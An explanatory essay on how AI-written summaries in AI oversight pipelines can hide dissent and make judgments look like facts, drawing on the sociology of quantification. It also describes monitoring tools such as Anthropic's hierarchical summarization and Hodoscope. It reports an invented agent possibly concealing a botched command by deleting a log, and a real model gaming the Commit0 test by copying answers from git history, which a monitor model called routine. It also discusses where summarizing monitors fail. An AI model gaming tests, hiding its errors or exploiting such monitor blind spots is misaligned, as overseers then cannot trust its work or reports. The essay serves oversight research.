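# AI-written summaries in the oversight of AI: do they make judgments look like facts?

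## What does it mean for a summary to make a judgment look like a fact?

AI oversight is the work of finding out what AI systems do and stepping in when they do something wrong. The companies that build the systems do most of it, and regulators, outside testers and business customers do some. Much of the work is reading users' ratings and comments on a chatbot's answers, staff reports of things that went wrong, and long records of what a model wrote and did in tests. Increasingly, the people who have to act on this material read summaries of it written by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more.

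An oversight pipeline is the chain of steps that carries evidence about an AI system from its source to the overseer, the person or model that judges the system's behavior and can act on that judgment. The original evidence is held in source records. Three common kinds are human feedback (ratings and comments on a model's behavior), incident reports (accounts that people write after a harm or a near miss) and evaluation transcripts (full logs of tests, including every command the model ran and what it returned). The summarizer is a language model that condenses source records for the overseer. A pipeline may have several summarizers in a row. For example, one model might condense each transcript and another condense the results, so that a manager reads only half a page. AI developers already run monitoring systems of this sort.

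Overseers have good reasons to use AI-written summaries, most obviously the volume of text. Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) describes governments that receive more comments, complaints and survey answers than anyone could absorb, and AI tools that sort in hours what used to take a team days or weeks. Her subject is public consultation, but a company with millions of chatbot conversations has the same problem. Even the transcript of a single AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) can run to hundreds of pages. Summaries can also protect privacy. Conversations contain medical questions and business secrets, and a reviewer can learn from a summary what kind of thing happened without seeing those details. Finally, an overseer who must decide today whether to switch a model off has no time to read everything first.

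### A deleted log file

Take an invented example. An AI agent is doing routine maintenance on a company's servers and deletes a log file, a file in which a computer keeps a running record of events. Ten reviewers read the transcript. Eight call the deletion an error. One is unsure. One suspects concealment, and adds a comment: the file held the record of a command that the agent had got wrong a minute earlier. The summarizer takes in all ten reviews and produces one line:

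> reviewers judged the deletion a benign error

Plenty of busy people would have written the same thing. Almost every word in it is a choice, though.

The summary uses "reviewers" without a number. English allows a bare plural to cover a majority, so the word isn't exactly false, but most readers will take it to mean that the reviewers agreed. They will attribute the majority's view to the unsure reviewer and the suspicious one, though neither accepted it. Leaving out the number hides their dissent (a judgment in the source records that conflicts with the majority's or with the summary's conclusion).

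Of the words in the line, "judged" shows most clearly that somebody formed an opinion. It also affects how certain that opinion sounds. Perhaps three of the eight wrote "probably an error" and one wrote "error, I guess". Using "judged" leaves out these hedges, the words or phrases that limit how strongly a claim is made.

The phrase "the deletion" reflects the summarizer's choice of what to include. The transcript shows which file the agent deleted, what the file contained and what the agent did just before. The summarizer reported the deletion without these details, including the only one that gave the tenth reviewer a reason for suspicion.

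None of the reviewers wrote "benign". Eight said "error", which means the agent did not intend the result. "Benign" adds that the error did no harm, or that there was no ill will. That is a verdict, meaning a conclusion about whether behavior was acceptable, harmful or suspicious, rather than a record of what happened. The summarizer added this part of the verdict, but because the subject of its sentence is "reviewers", the reader attributes all of it to them.

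The line also mentions neither the summarizer nor the person who wrote its instructions, which may well have asked for one sentence on the consensus view. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a philosophical article about AI in high-stakes decisions such as sentencing and medical care, Susienka argues that the distance between a system's builders and those who see its output hides how many people were involved, which creates an illusion of objectivity. The same distance separates the overseer from whoever wrote the summarizer's instructions.

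In a weekly table, the line might be shortened further to "Log deletion: benign error. Closed.", which no longer mentions the reviewers either. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss uncertainty absorption. Once someone counts the table's "benign errors", there is also commensuration, the turning of different qualities into amounts on one scale. The "Closed" entry resembles the end of a process described in the sociology of science. According to TU Delft's *Laboratory Life*, a course abstract of Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's book of that name, a scientific statement becomes an objective fact through negotiation in the laboratory, and by the end no trace of the original theoretical statement remains.

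In a search for concealment, a comment from one reviewer in ten matters, though it would hardly matter in an opinion poll. The comment is a reason to look further, which the summary lost, and someone with access to the backups might settle the question in five minutes.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that AI-written summaries turn judgments into apparent facts contains four claims:

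1. Summarizing requires judgment.
2. The signs of that judgment disappear from the text.
3. Readers then trust the result more, or check the source records less.
4. The evidence that oversight relies on gets worse as a result.

Summarizing requires judgment almost by definition, because shortening a text means leaving things out, and somebody or something has to decide which things. Noveck writes of public comments that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. Even the tally "8 error, 1 unsure, 1 concealment" depends on someone having chosen those three categories. Showing again that summaries contain choices would only support claim 1, and the dispute is over the other three claims.

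Researchers can check whether a summary drops the signs of judgment by comparing it with its source. A short summary can keep most of them, as in "Eight of ten reviewers called it an error; one suspected concealment," but sometimes they are lost. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation, among others, for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. When a small language model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the report, it simply gave the disease as the cause. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch discusses research that measured AI summaries of science against the papers' abstracts, and replies that whether a lost qualifier is a fault depends on what one thinks summaries are for. That is a fair defense for popular science but a weaker one in oversight, where one purpose of a summary is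 to help someone decide whether to look further, and that decision often depends on the qualifiers.

Claim 3 has two parts, both about readers, and one can be true without the other. An overseer may stop opening transcripts because the summary is quicker to read, while trusting the summary no more than it deserves. An overseer may also be unable to check the transcripts, however much or little it trusts the summary, because they are private or because the overseer is itself a model that receives only the summary.

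Whether a summary makes the evidence worse depends on what it replaced. The line about the log file did damage if someone would otherwise have read all ten reviews carefully, but even a poor summary may be better than a folder that nobody opened. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites earlier crowdsourcing research in which summaries helped people judge more efficiently whether documents matched a search query, with a small loss of accuracy. It also warns that summarizing risks distorting the outcome of an evaluation. Overseeing an AI system involves rarer and more serious mistakes, and there are few direct tests of the people who do this work.

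### What "laundering" means

Critics of these summaries often use the word "laundering", by analogy with criminals who mix illicit cash into the takings of a legal business so that it looks like ordinary income. In a 2016 talk, the technologist Maciej Cegłowski said that "machine learning is like money laundering for bias". *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) quotes the remark and develops a broader idea, agency laundering, in which a person uses a process to hide their responsibility for an outcome.

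Their opening case, which involves no computer, is about a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but dreads the row. The chair appoints a committee of people already known to oppose the subject, then tells those who complain that the committee made the decision. The definition drawn from this case has five conditions: someone (1) is morally responsible for a matter, (2) ensures that some other person or process has a causal part in it, (3) credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, (4) thereby obscures how much of the outcome was their own doing, and (5) so fails to give a proper account of it.

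The log file example can meet all five conditions. Suppose the company's head of safety is responsible for the agent and routes the reviews through a summarizer. He or she presents the output as a neutral digest, which hides the effect of choosing the instructions and reading only one line. When a customer asks why nobody investigated, the head of safety answers that "the review found a benign error". That answer describes the process but leaves out the choices. Delegation alone doesn't meet the definition. Rubel and his co-authors contrast their scheming chair with one who sends the question to a committee out of a real commitment to shared government. The second chair may expect the same result, but has to explain only the decision to delegate, which isn't hidden.

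Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering requires an intent to deceive, though they say that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition. In the debate over AI-written text, it is clearer that intent isn't required, because what gets laundered is a claim, and the fault lies in how one step passes it to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe a chain of AI components in which one makes an uncertain decision and passes on an output that doesn't show the uncertainty, such as a search query, a completed form or a fluent answer. The next component receives the decision but no information about how close it was. They call this a many-to-one projection, since very different degrees of doubt produce the same output. In the log file example, suppose the summarizer writes its line whenever at least six of the ten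 reviewers say "error". Fifteen different tallies then produce the same seven words, ranging from all ten reviewers saying "error" to six saying "error" and four suspecting concealment.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a more formal definition. A weakly supported claim crosses a boundary that the system trusts, such as a call to a software tool, and the system then treats it as strongly supported, although no step added an observation or a validated rule of inference. Romanchuk and Bondar blame systems that put a language model's opinion in the same category as a sensor reading or a database record. They report no experiments in this position paper, and their remedy of always ranking a model's output as weak evidence seems too blunt for summaries, some of which are careful and easy to check. The core of the definition is still useful. A summary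 launders a judgment when the judgment gains credibility by appearing in the summary, although nobody has added evidence.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) provides some experimental support for this mechanism. It used 100 made-up claims, such as the founding date of a fictional place, and surrounded each with web pages that all led back to one weak source, in one case an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o judged it correctly for 97 of the 100 claims, but its summaries often didn't convey that judgment. When the next step in the chain received only the summary, 76 of 100 answers treated the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut that number to 3. GPT-4o is an old model, and the rate may be much lower in newer pipelines. When models answered straight from the pages, GPT-4o treated a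 weak claim as established 72 times in 100, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The task was also web research on invented topics, so it shows that doubts can be lost when one step passes a summary to the next, but not how often this happens in AI oversight.

A laundered claim may be true or false. The guessed founding date might be correct, and the eight reviewers may well be right about the log file.

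### False summaries and misleading ones

Hallucination is a better-known fault of language models. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, uses the word for outputs that seem plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. A summary that falsely reported that there were twelve reviewers, or that the agent had deleted a database, would be a hallucination, and anyone who compared it with the source records could catch it.

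Researchers commonly look for such errors one sentence at a time. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a sentence counts as explicitly supported if the document logically implies it and contains an equivalent for every event, relation or state it mentions. A strict checker using that standard should flag "benign", which has no equivalent in the ten reviews. Suppose the summarizer then revises the summary to say: "Eight reviewers called the deletion an error. The agent was carrying out routine maintenance at the time." Both sentences pass, but a reader will still think the matter is settled and won't learn of the suspected concealment. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) calls one form of this decontextualization, where a summary sentence changes the meaning of its source by removing context that the meaning depended on. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that missing background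 was the main reason otherwise factual news previews misled readers, and that restoring a little of it was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

A summary can also make a judgment look like a fact through order and phrasing. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three in favor and three against, across 160 scenarios in areas such as finance and health care. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another in the role of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. Even with the goal, the summaries included about 99 percent of both the favorable and the unfavorable facts. But favorable facts tended to come earlier, and the phrasing shifted toward the goal in all 12 configurations. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900". This isn't evidence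 that ordinary oversight summaries lean one way, because a summarizer with neutral instructions has no such goal. But a developer who prompts for a reassuring account of a test could get one in which every fact is correct.

Automatic checking, at least in its usual form, does not solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as checkers of AI-written clinical notes, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the eight checker designs scored the flawed note below the good one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers suggest this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. The study covers medicine rather than AI oversight, and its lead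 author works for a company in the evaluation business, but the log-file case presents a similar difficulty. A model that checks the corrected summary for mistakes will find two true sentences, neither of which includes the tenth reviewer's comment.

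## How do numbers and rankings gain more authority than the judgments behind them?

A summary can be true in every sentence and still omit one reviewer's suspicion, and a busy overseer may then treat the matter as settled. Historians and sociologists described a similar problem with numbers long before language models existed. People treat a cost estimate or a school's ranking as a plain fact, although somebody chose what to count, how to weigh it and what to ignore. The classic studies are about dams, accountants and law schools rather than AI oversight, so they can suggest what might go wrong there but not how often it does.

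### Rules as an answer to suspicion

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that statistics spread because officials and professions used them to answer outsiders' distrust, rather than because other fields copied what had worked in physics. An unelected official who relies on personal judgment can't answer a charge of bias by pointing to the voters, as an elected politician can. But a decision made by the numbers, Porter wrote, has "at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal".

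In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective" rather than roughly "true". An objective result, in this sense, comes from explicit rules rather than from the person applying them. Such a result can still mislead people, and Porter notes that perfectly legal company accounts often do.

Income tax is his plainest example. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, but many would find reasons to pay less. It could appoint "accountant-kings" to decide what each person owes, and they might do a better job than fixed rules would. But their decisions would differ from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So governments write detailed tax codes, and nobody has to believe the codes are perfectly just.

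In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of American accounting argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts, and the regulators largely won. Porter therefore sees a profession's dependence on numbers as a sign of weakness. Economists who calculate the costs and benefits of public projects can get close to the decision because others assume they only apply the method. Porter describes their influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". In the Triple Canopy interview *the greatest number*, he says that having the authority to deviate from rules is a source of power.

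People who know one another well can rely less on numbers. *In Numbers We Trust*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Porter's book, highlights the book's last chapter, on high-energy physicists. They depend mainly on a detailed sense of which colleagues to trust about what, and treat refereed publication and quantitative technique as secondary.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, had to work among strangers and rivals. A 1936 law required that a flood-control project's expected benefits exceed its costs. The members of Congress who supervised the Corps mostly wanted projects for their own districts and didn't examine the figures closely, but the projects' opponents did. Electric utilities objected to power from public dams, and railroads objected to canals. Their representatives at the hearings made the Corps explain how it sampled, how much freight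 it expected on a waterway and which interest rates it assumed. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its estimates as a matter of discretion.

Rivalry within the government caused even more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, an agency that builds irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on California's Kings River. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. Each agency measured the benefits by its own method and got results that contradicted the other's, and the agencies fought publicly for more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another fight.

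The estimates still required judgment under the new rules. Somebody had to pick an interest rate, and Porter says accountants' gray suits and apparently routine computations conceal "many surreptitious acts of judgment". But a written method gave the railroads' experts something specific to attack.

### Doubts that don't reach the next desk

Doubts can get lost inside an organization whether or not judgments are expressed as numbers. *Organizations* (1958), by James March and Herbert Simon, calls this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusions. The recipients can refuse to believe the conclusions but can rarely check them, so the people closest to the evidence gain influence over everyone who receives their conclusions. March and Simon also saw a use for this, because a company's sales, purchasing and production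 departments need to plan from the same sales forecast, even a shaky one.

In the invented log-file case, the reviewers' doubts were lost before the deletion reached the weekly table. Suppose that at the end of the quarter an executive receives a single row listing 41 benign errors and zero cases of suspected concealment. Nobody lied in producing it. The executive can doubt the zero, but checking it would require someone to reopen the reviews behind all 41 cases.

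Disagreement can disappear from whole disciplines in the same way. Statisticians have argued, often bitterly, about how to draw conclusions from data. In the 1920s and 1930s Ronald Fisher built one approach around designed experiments, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson soon developed a rival. According to Porter, psychologists, sociologists and economists then wrote their own textbooks, which blended the competing approaches and presented the mixture simply as statistics. Students learned that there was one correct procedure and that anyone who departed from it was sloppy or dishonest. This made the method look more certain than the statisticians who invented its parts would have allowed.

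### One scale for different things

The executive's row also depends on someone's decision that 41 different events were the same kind of thing. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Prices and exam grades are everyday examples. They analyze commensuration as a form of power and ask what is at stake when people insist that something is incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can adequately measure it.

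A small invented calculation makes the power visible. Suppose raters score two chatbot answers to a medical question from 0 to 10. Answer A gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, and answer B gets 6 for accuracy and 9 for kindness. If the company weights the two qualities equally, the totals are

- A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5
- B: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5

and B is the better answer. If accuracy counts for 80 percent, A wins by 8.0 to 6.6. The raters' scores are the same in both cases. Whoever set the weights decided the winner, but a reader who sees only "B, 7.5" will probably think that the raters did.

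A figure is also easier to use once its weights and raters are out of sight. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder argue in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) that the absence of context and authors makes numbers easy to remember, repeat and compare, and also makes them seem more authoritative. A reader who never sees the choices behind a number has nothing specific to object to. Indexes and rankings combine other measurements, so they are even further removed from the original judgments. Mennicken and Espeland write in *What's New with Numbers?* (2019) that these "measures of measures" often take on a life of their own and seem precise, though they aren't necessarily so.

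Some scientists have considered it a virtue to leave the author out of a judgment. Karl Pearson, a founder of mathematical statistics, held that a scientist should "strive at self-elimination in his judgments" and make arguments that are as true for everyone else as for himself. Porter finds that American social scientists took up this philosophy eagerly because they needed the credibility, whereas European experts more often belonged to an elite that people already believed.

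### What rankings did to law schools

U.S. News & World Report, an American magazine, ranks the country's law schools every year. Espeland and Sauder used these rankings to study reactivity, the change in behavior that comes from being measured or reported on. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview about their research, Espeland recalls that the rankings were still fairly new, so long-serving staff could describe what had changed. The main evidence is interviews with deans, other administrators and professors. The pair's book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), draws on more than 200 interviews, some with students. A number of people told them the project was fantastic but refused to let them study their own law schools.

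Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind the changes they found. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that comes true because people act on it. Reputation surveys then made up 40 percent of a school's score. U.S. News asked deans, professors and practicing lawyers to rate nearly two hundred schools, though few people know much about more than a handful. Some respondents relied on earlier rankings, and the magazine counted their answers as new evidence of reputation even though they partly repeated its own previous results.

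Applicants' choices can also turn a chance difference in rank into a real difference between schools. Suppose one of two equally good schools lands a few places higher by chance. More strong applicants choose it, their test scores raise its next rating, and after some years it has the stronger students. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, looked for this effect in data on U.S. law schools from 1996 to 2003. They found that rank significantly affected the decisions of both applicants and schools, and that for some schools those decisions changed the student body in ways that affected later ranks. They concluded that the rankings help create differences between schools by magnifying small and statistically random distinctions. This is stronger evidence than the interviews alone, because deans might be wrong about why applicants go elsewhere.

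The other mechanism is commensuration. U.S. News applied one formula to schools with different purposes, including some that trained lawyers for public service. One school in Espeland and Sauder's study saw itself as an "access" school, which opened the profession to people other law schools would turn away. Many such students arrive with low test scores, and the formula counted those scores against the school. Because the formula didn't measure access, what the school saw as its mission appeared in the ranking only as poor performance. The school came under pressure to become more selective, and so to give up what made it different.

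Schools also spent money and effort on improving the figures themselves. Some moved scholarship funds toward applicants with high scores, and some shifted weaker applicants into part-time programs, whose students' scores U.S. News didn't count at the time. Sauder says in an interview with Ossandón and colleagues that associate deans, who gathered the data, knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs because the numbers weren't high enough. Skill at managing the numbers became a qualification for the post.

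Not all of these effects will follow every published measurement. Law schools compete for the same applicants, who have one famous list to consult, and a school can rise only if another falls. Sauder prefers to call the two mechanisms concepts rather than a model, and says they still work well in new situations, though there may be others to add. Espeland now thinks their account understated how much numbers help create what they measure. Something like that could happen with the executive's "benign errors", a category created as a heading for a table, because a company that sets a target for the category will soon have staff who manage it.

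### People who doubted the numbers and used them anyway

The deans could explain in detail what the rankings formula missed, and having to justify or deplore a rank every year gave them reason to examine how U.S. News calculated it. Espeland and Sauder count this scrutiny among the effects of the rankings. Even so, the deans' early attempts to resist the rankings failed because applicants read them, and the deans couldn't control where applicants chose to go. Espeland describes a dean who knows what is best for the school but can't do it, because the dean is accountable to an algorithm that someone else built.

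A number can have authority over people who don't believe it if they have to answer to others who do. Members of an AI safety team, for example, might know that the weekly summary is crude and still have to explain any bad week to an executive who reads nothing else.

Sauder suspects that the deans' discomfort has faded. Some of those he interviewed remembered the time before rankings, whereas newer deans took the job knowing they would have to deal with them. Hiring committees now ask candidates what they would do about the school's rank or reputation. A dean who has planned around the numbers from the start may have little reason to question them, though Sauder calls this an open empirical question.

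Alain Desrosières was a leading historian of statistics who had first worked as an administrator at France's national statistics institute. In *How "Real" Are Statistics?* (2001), he described four attitudes that people take toward a statistic, a finer division than believers and doubters. An invented example of a statistic is that 96 percent of an AI agent's reviewed actions were harmless.

- Someone who thinks like an astronomer assumes that a true percentage exists, as a star has a true position, and asks how large the error is.
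- An accountant's attitude is more practical. The figure is real enough if the team followed the agreed procedure and the totals add up.
- An analyst who downloads the data asks whether it behaves sensibly, for instance whether the share falls when the agent gets harder tasks. If the results hang together, the analyst has little reason to ask how anyone coded the cases.
- The fourth attitude is to treat the categories as conventions that people negotiated, and to ask who decided what would count as harmless.

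Only people with the fourth attitude are likely to look for the tenth reviewer. The other three attitudes aren't foolish, because hardly anyone could do a day's work while questioning every definition. The same person may hold several of these attitudes in one day. A statistician may spend the morning arguing over what counts as "harmless", then treat the percentage as settled when a regulator calls after lunch.

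### Numbers against the powerful

The judgment that numbers replaced was quite often favoritism, though critics of quantification sometimes write as if it were wise and sensitive. In a case from 70 BC that Mennicken and Espeland mention, Cicero used figures as evidence against Gaius Verres, a well-connected Roman official he accused of corruption. He warned his audience that the figures were dull but asked them to pay attention, because they showed that Verres had made indecent profits from collecting taxes. Mennicken and Espeland add that Cicero's own calculations were suspect.

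Porter makes a similar point about medicine and schools. American drug regulators wanted statistical tests because, in such a disputed field, outsiders found it hard to tell expert discretion from arbitrariness. In schools, standardized tests helped calm parents who thought their child deserved to move up faster. In both fields, measurements shifted some power from the doctors and teachers who knew the patients and pupils to more distant people, such as regulators and administrators. Whether that was a gain depends on whether those doctors and teachers deserved trust.

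The same holds for AI companies. If a company says only "Our experts reviewed the incidents and are satisfied," a regulator has nothing to check. A count of incidents by type simplifies what happened, but the regulator can compare it with last year's count and ask why it changed. *A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) calls for an ethics of numbers, which is a more useful goal than doing without them.

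### How far the argument carries over to prose

None of these writers studied machine-written summaries, so applying their ideas to such summaries is an inference. Mennicken and Espeland caution against using a single account even for all kinds of quantification, and a paragraph of English differs more from a law school's rank than one kind of number does from another.

Still, parts of the argument also apply to words. Porter extends his remark about decisions made by the numbers to decisions made "by explicit rules of some other sort". March and Simon's uncertainty absorption can happen in a memo or a conversation. And a one-line summary resembles a rank in ways that mattered to Espeland and Sauder. It is short, easy to paste into a table or an email, and separated from the people who made the judgments. In the experiment by Jiao, Liao and Sun, readers treated weak claims as established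 once a summary had lost its sourcing. This gives some support to the last similarity, but the readers were models, and human overseers may react differently.

Commensuration applies less well to written summaries, because they can't be averaged or ranked as numbers can. Much of the law schools' trouble came from competing on a single scale, which a collection of summaries doesn't create. Reactivity could still arise if people or AI systems learned which behavior gets a favorable summary, but it would probably work differently. The protection is also easily lost, because a manager who sorts the summaries into types and counts them has created a scale. The counts then depend on both the summarizer's wording and the manager's sorting, and a reader of the table sees neither judgment.

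Prose can also express doubt. Statisticians can attach a margin of error to a number, but readers of a ranking tend to see only the rank. When Ossandón asked Sauder what he would do as a dean, Sauder said he would try to teach people that a change of one place means nothing while a change of ten might. A summarizer can convey doubt in four words, such as "one reviewer suspected concealment". Hedges are therefore easier to keep in prose than in a ranking, but losing them may do more harm. Many readers know that an average conceals a spread of opinion. A sentence without a hedge gives them no such warning, and because the writer could have added "probably", they may assume that nobody had any doubt. This last point is a guess about readers that the sociological studies don't test.

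The differences over rules seem more serious. The railroads could challenge the Corps of Engineers because an outsider could change one part of the calculation, such as the interest rate, and work out the result again. A summarizer follows no such public rule. Its developer may keep the instructions private, and the same instructions can produce different summaries of the same ten reviews on different days. A company can fix the model version and settings so that the text is the same each time, but the summary will then just leave out the same thing each time. A rule in Porter's sense lets an outsider work out in advance what the result should be in a given case. No one can reliably predict from a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, that it will drop a lone suspicion. They have to test it on many cases.

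An AI-written summary may therefore gain the authority of following rules without being held to them. It comes from a machine with no career to protect and no friends to favor, which is roughly what people wanted from the self-effacing accountant. But an accountant who broke the rules could lose an argument about it in front of other accountants. This is an inference from Porter's history, and the difference between an accountant and a summarizer isn't absolute, since Porter says that rules never enforce themselves and that following them is always a matter of degree. A developer can also narrow the difference with an instruction such as "report every mention of concealment and how many reviewers made it", because anyone with access to the reviews can check whether the summary follows it.

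Someone also has to want to check the judgments behind a number or summary. The Corps spelled out its methods because utilities, railroads and a rival agency had money at stake and kept asking. Much AI oversight happens inside the company that built the system, where those who wrote the summary's instructions, those who read the summary and those who would have to deal with a bad result may all report to the same executive. Producing a statistic also takes work, which Espeland and Stevens treat as one of the five dimensions of quantification. Clerks have to agree on categories and apply them, and as they do, they can object that a case doesn't fit. A language model can condense ten reviews in seconds without anyone having to agree on categories first.

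## How do AI developers use AI-written summaries to oversee models?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began using AI-written summaries for monitoring partly because classifiers missed too much. Classifiers, which developers usually use to monitor their models, are programs that learn to recognize particular harms and reduce each interaction to a score. In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues illustrated the problem with an example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks innocent on its own, so the fraud shows up only across many of them. A classifier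 may also overlook harms it wasn't trained to find.

Their alternative is hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. Anthropic uses it alongside classifiers.

### From a click to a report on a user

In the first step, the summarizer reads everything Claude received during an interaction, including images, and everything Claude produced. It can condense hundreds of thousands of tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process) into a summary of a few hundred. The summary is supposed to cover the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Outcomes and languages are mostly matters of record, but the user's intent is an interpretation unless the user stated it truthfully.

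A model can read hundreds of these short summaries at once. In the second step, the model reads a batch of them, usually from a single user, and writes a usage summary. The usage summary breaks down what the user has been doing, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions so that a person can look them up.

The instructions also define harm tiers, with examples of harmful behavior for each, and the model assigns a tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide what its staff should review. The summarizer's output therefore openly includes a judgment as well as a description. A reviewer can dispute a tier more easily than a word like "benign" in the middle of a sentence. The model may also flag overtly harmful behavior that the instructions don't mention, as it did when users tried to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

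A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team then reads the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and the team can warn or ban the user. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as access to the original conversations.

Another Anthropic summarizing system, Clio, groups summaries of similar interactions from many users to show broad patterns. Only the Safeguards team uses hierarchical summarization, which allows a close look at individual users.

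### What the staff ratings measured

Sumers and colleagues report that safeguards staff compared summaries of single interactions with the full originals, which came from real users and the company's own testers. The staff rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Counting "Yes" and "Mostly" together, 96 percent of the summaries were accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98 percent were complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, and today's much stronger models may well do better.

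Those are good results, but small error rates add up when a model summarizes summaries. If 2 percent of interaction summaries lack something important, a usage summary built from 300 of them draws on about six incomplete ones. These may do no harm if they are scattered at random over routine work, but if the summarizer tends to leave out the same thing each time, the usage summary might miss a whole pattern of behavior.

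The ratings also don't show whether reviewers would have made different decisions after reading the full record. Anthropic could test this by giving one group of reviewers only the summaries and another group only the originals for the same cases, then comparing the harm tiers they chose. Sumers and colleagues report no such comparison. A summary can be rated highly for completeness and still be slanted by its order and phrasing, as in the JANUS experiment.

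Sumers and colleagues write that usage summaries, which reviewers read first, are "harder to measure" because they contain more abstract inferences. Reviewers who tested the summaries during their work found them highly reliable, though the post gives no percentage. But they opened the originals only after agreeing that a summary looked suspicious. This procedure can expose false alarms but not harmful users whose summaries sound innocent, because reviewers judge those users from the summary alone. Anthropic then used the reviewers' judgments as the standard for measuring how well the model assigned harm tiers, so the measurement can't detect those missed users either.

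### One line for the action, one for the motive

Monitors that look for known harms are bad at catching misbehavior that nobody has thought of yet. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding such misbehavior, built at Carnegie Mellon University rather than at an AI company. For each action that an AI agent takes, such as running a command or editing a file, a model reads the action and the computer's response and writes a two-line summary, with about ten words per line. The first line states what the agent did, and the second begins with "For" and gives what the instructions call the "inferred motivation".

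One example in the instructions is a command that displays lines 360 to 380 of a file. The recommended summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file" followed by "For inspecting surrounding logic". The summarizer has to leave out file and program names, so that the same action in two projects gets nearly the same description. It also has to describe a failed action as a failure.

Anyone with the log can check the first line, because the log contains the command and the response. The second line is a judgment about the agent's purpose, which the log doesn't contain. For example, the command `git log` lists the past changes to a software project. A programmer might run it to learn how a bug arose, while an agent taking a coding test might run it to find the correct answer and copy it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which an agent had used the command to get the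 answer, and the model called it "a routine investigation step". Once they described the trick, the model identified the problem immediately.

In the invented log-file case, all ten reviewers would accept "Deleted a log file". But a second line such as "For cleaning up after maintenance" would answer the question they disagreed on without giving any evidence.

Hodoscope limits the damage by asking a person to look at the original action before reaching a verdict. It places each two-line summary on a two-dimensional map, with similar summaries close together. Then it compares groups of actions, for example those of different models taking the same test. At any point *p* on the map, the score for group *g* is

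> Δ_g(*p*) = density of group *g* at *p* − average density of the other groups at *p*

A high score means that one model does something much more often than the others do. The reviewer clicks on a few points in that area and reads both the summary and the raw command. It may not matter much here if the summary gets the model's motive wrong. If the summarizer gives every `git log` command the same innocent explanation, the commands will still land close together, and a model that uses them unusually often will still stand out.

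That comparison exposed a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of commands for browsing the project's history. The test's makers had left the removed code in that history, and the model was copying it. After they fixed the flaw, its score fell from 50 percent to 18.8 percent, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points.

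Zhong and colleagues also measured how much reading the tool saves, using Commit0 and two other tests with known cheating. A reviewer who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would reach a confirmed case after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. Short summaries made misbehavior easier to find in these tests. When the researchers mapped the raw text instead, the first case came later in all three, and in one it moved from about third place to thirty-first. All three were coding tests, and in each the cheating was common enough to form a cluster. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehavior in a single run may not form a cluster, and that behavior common to every group is harder to spot.

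### How transcripts become a system card

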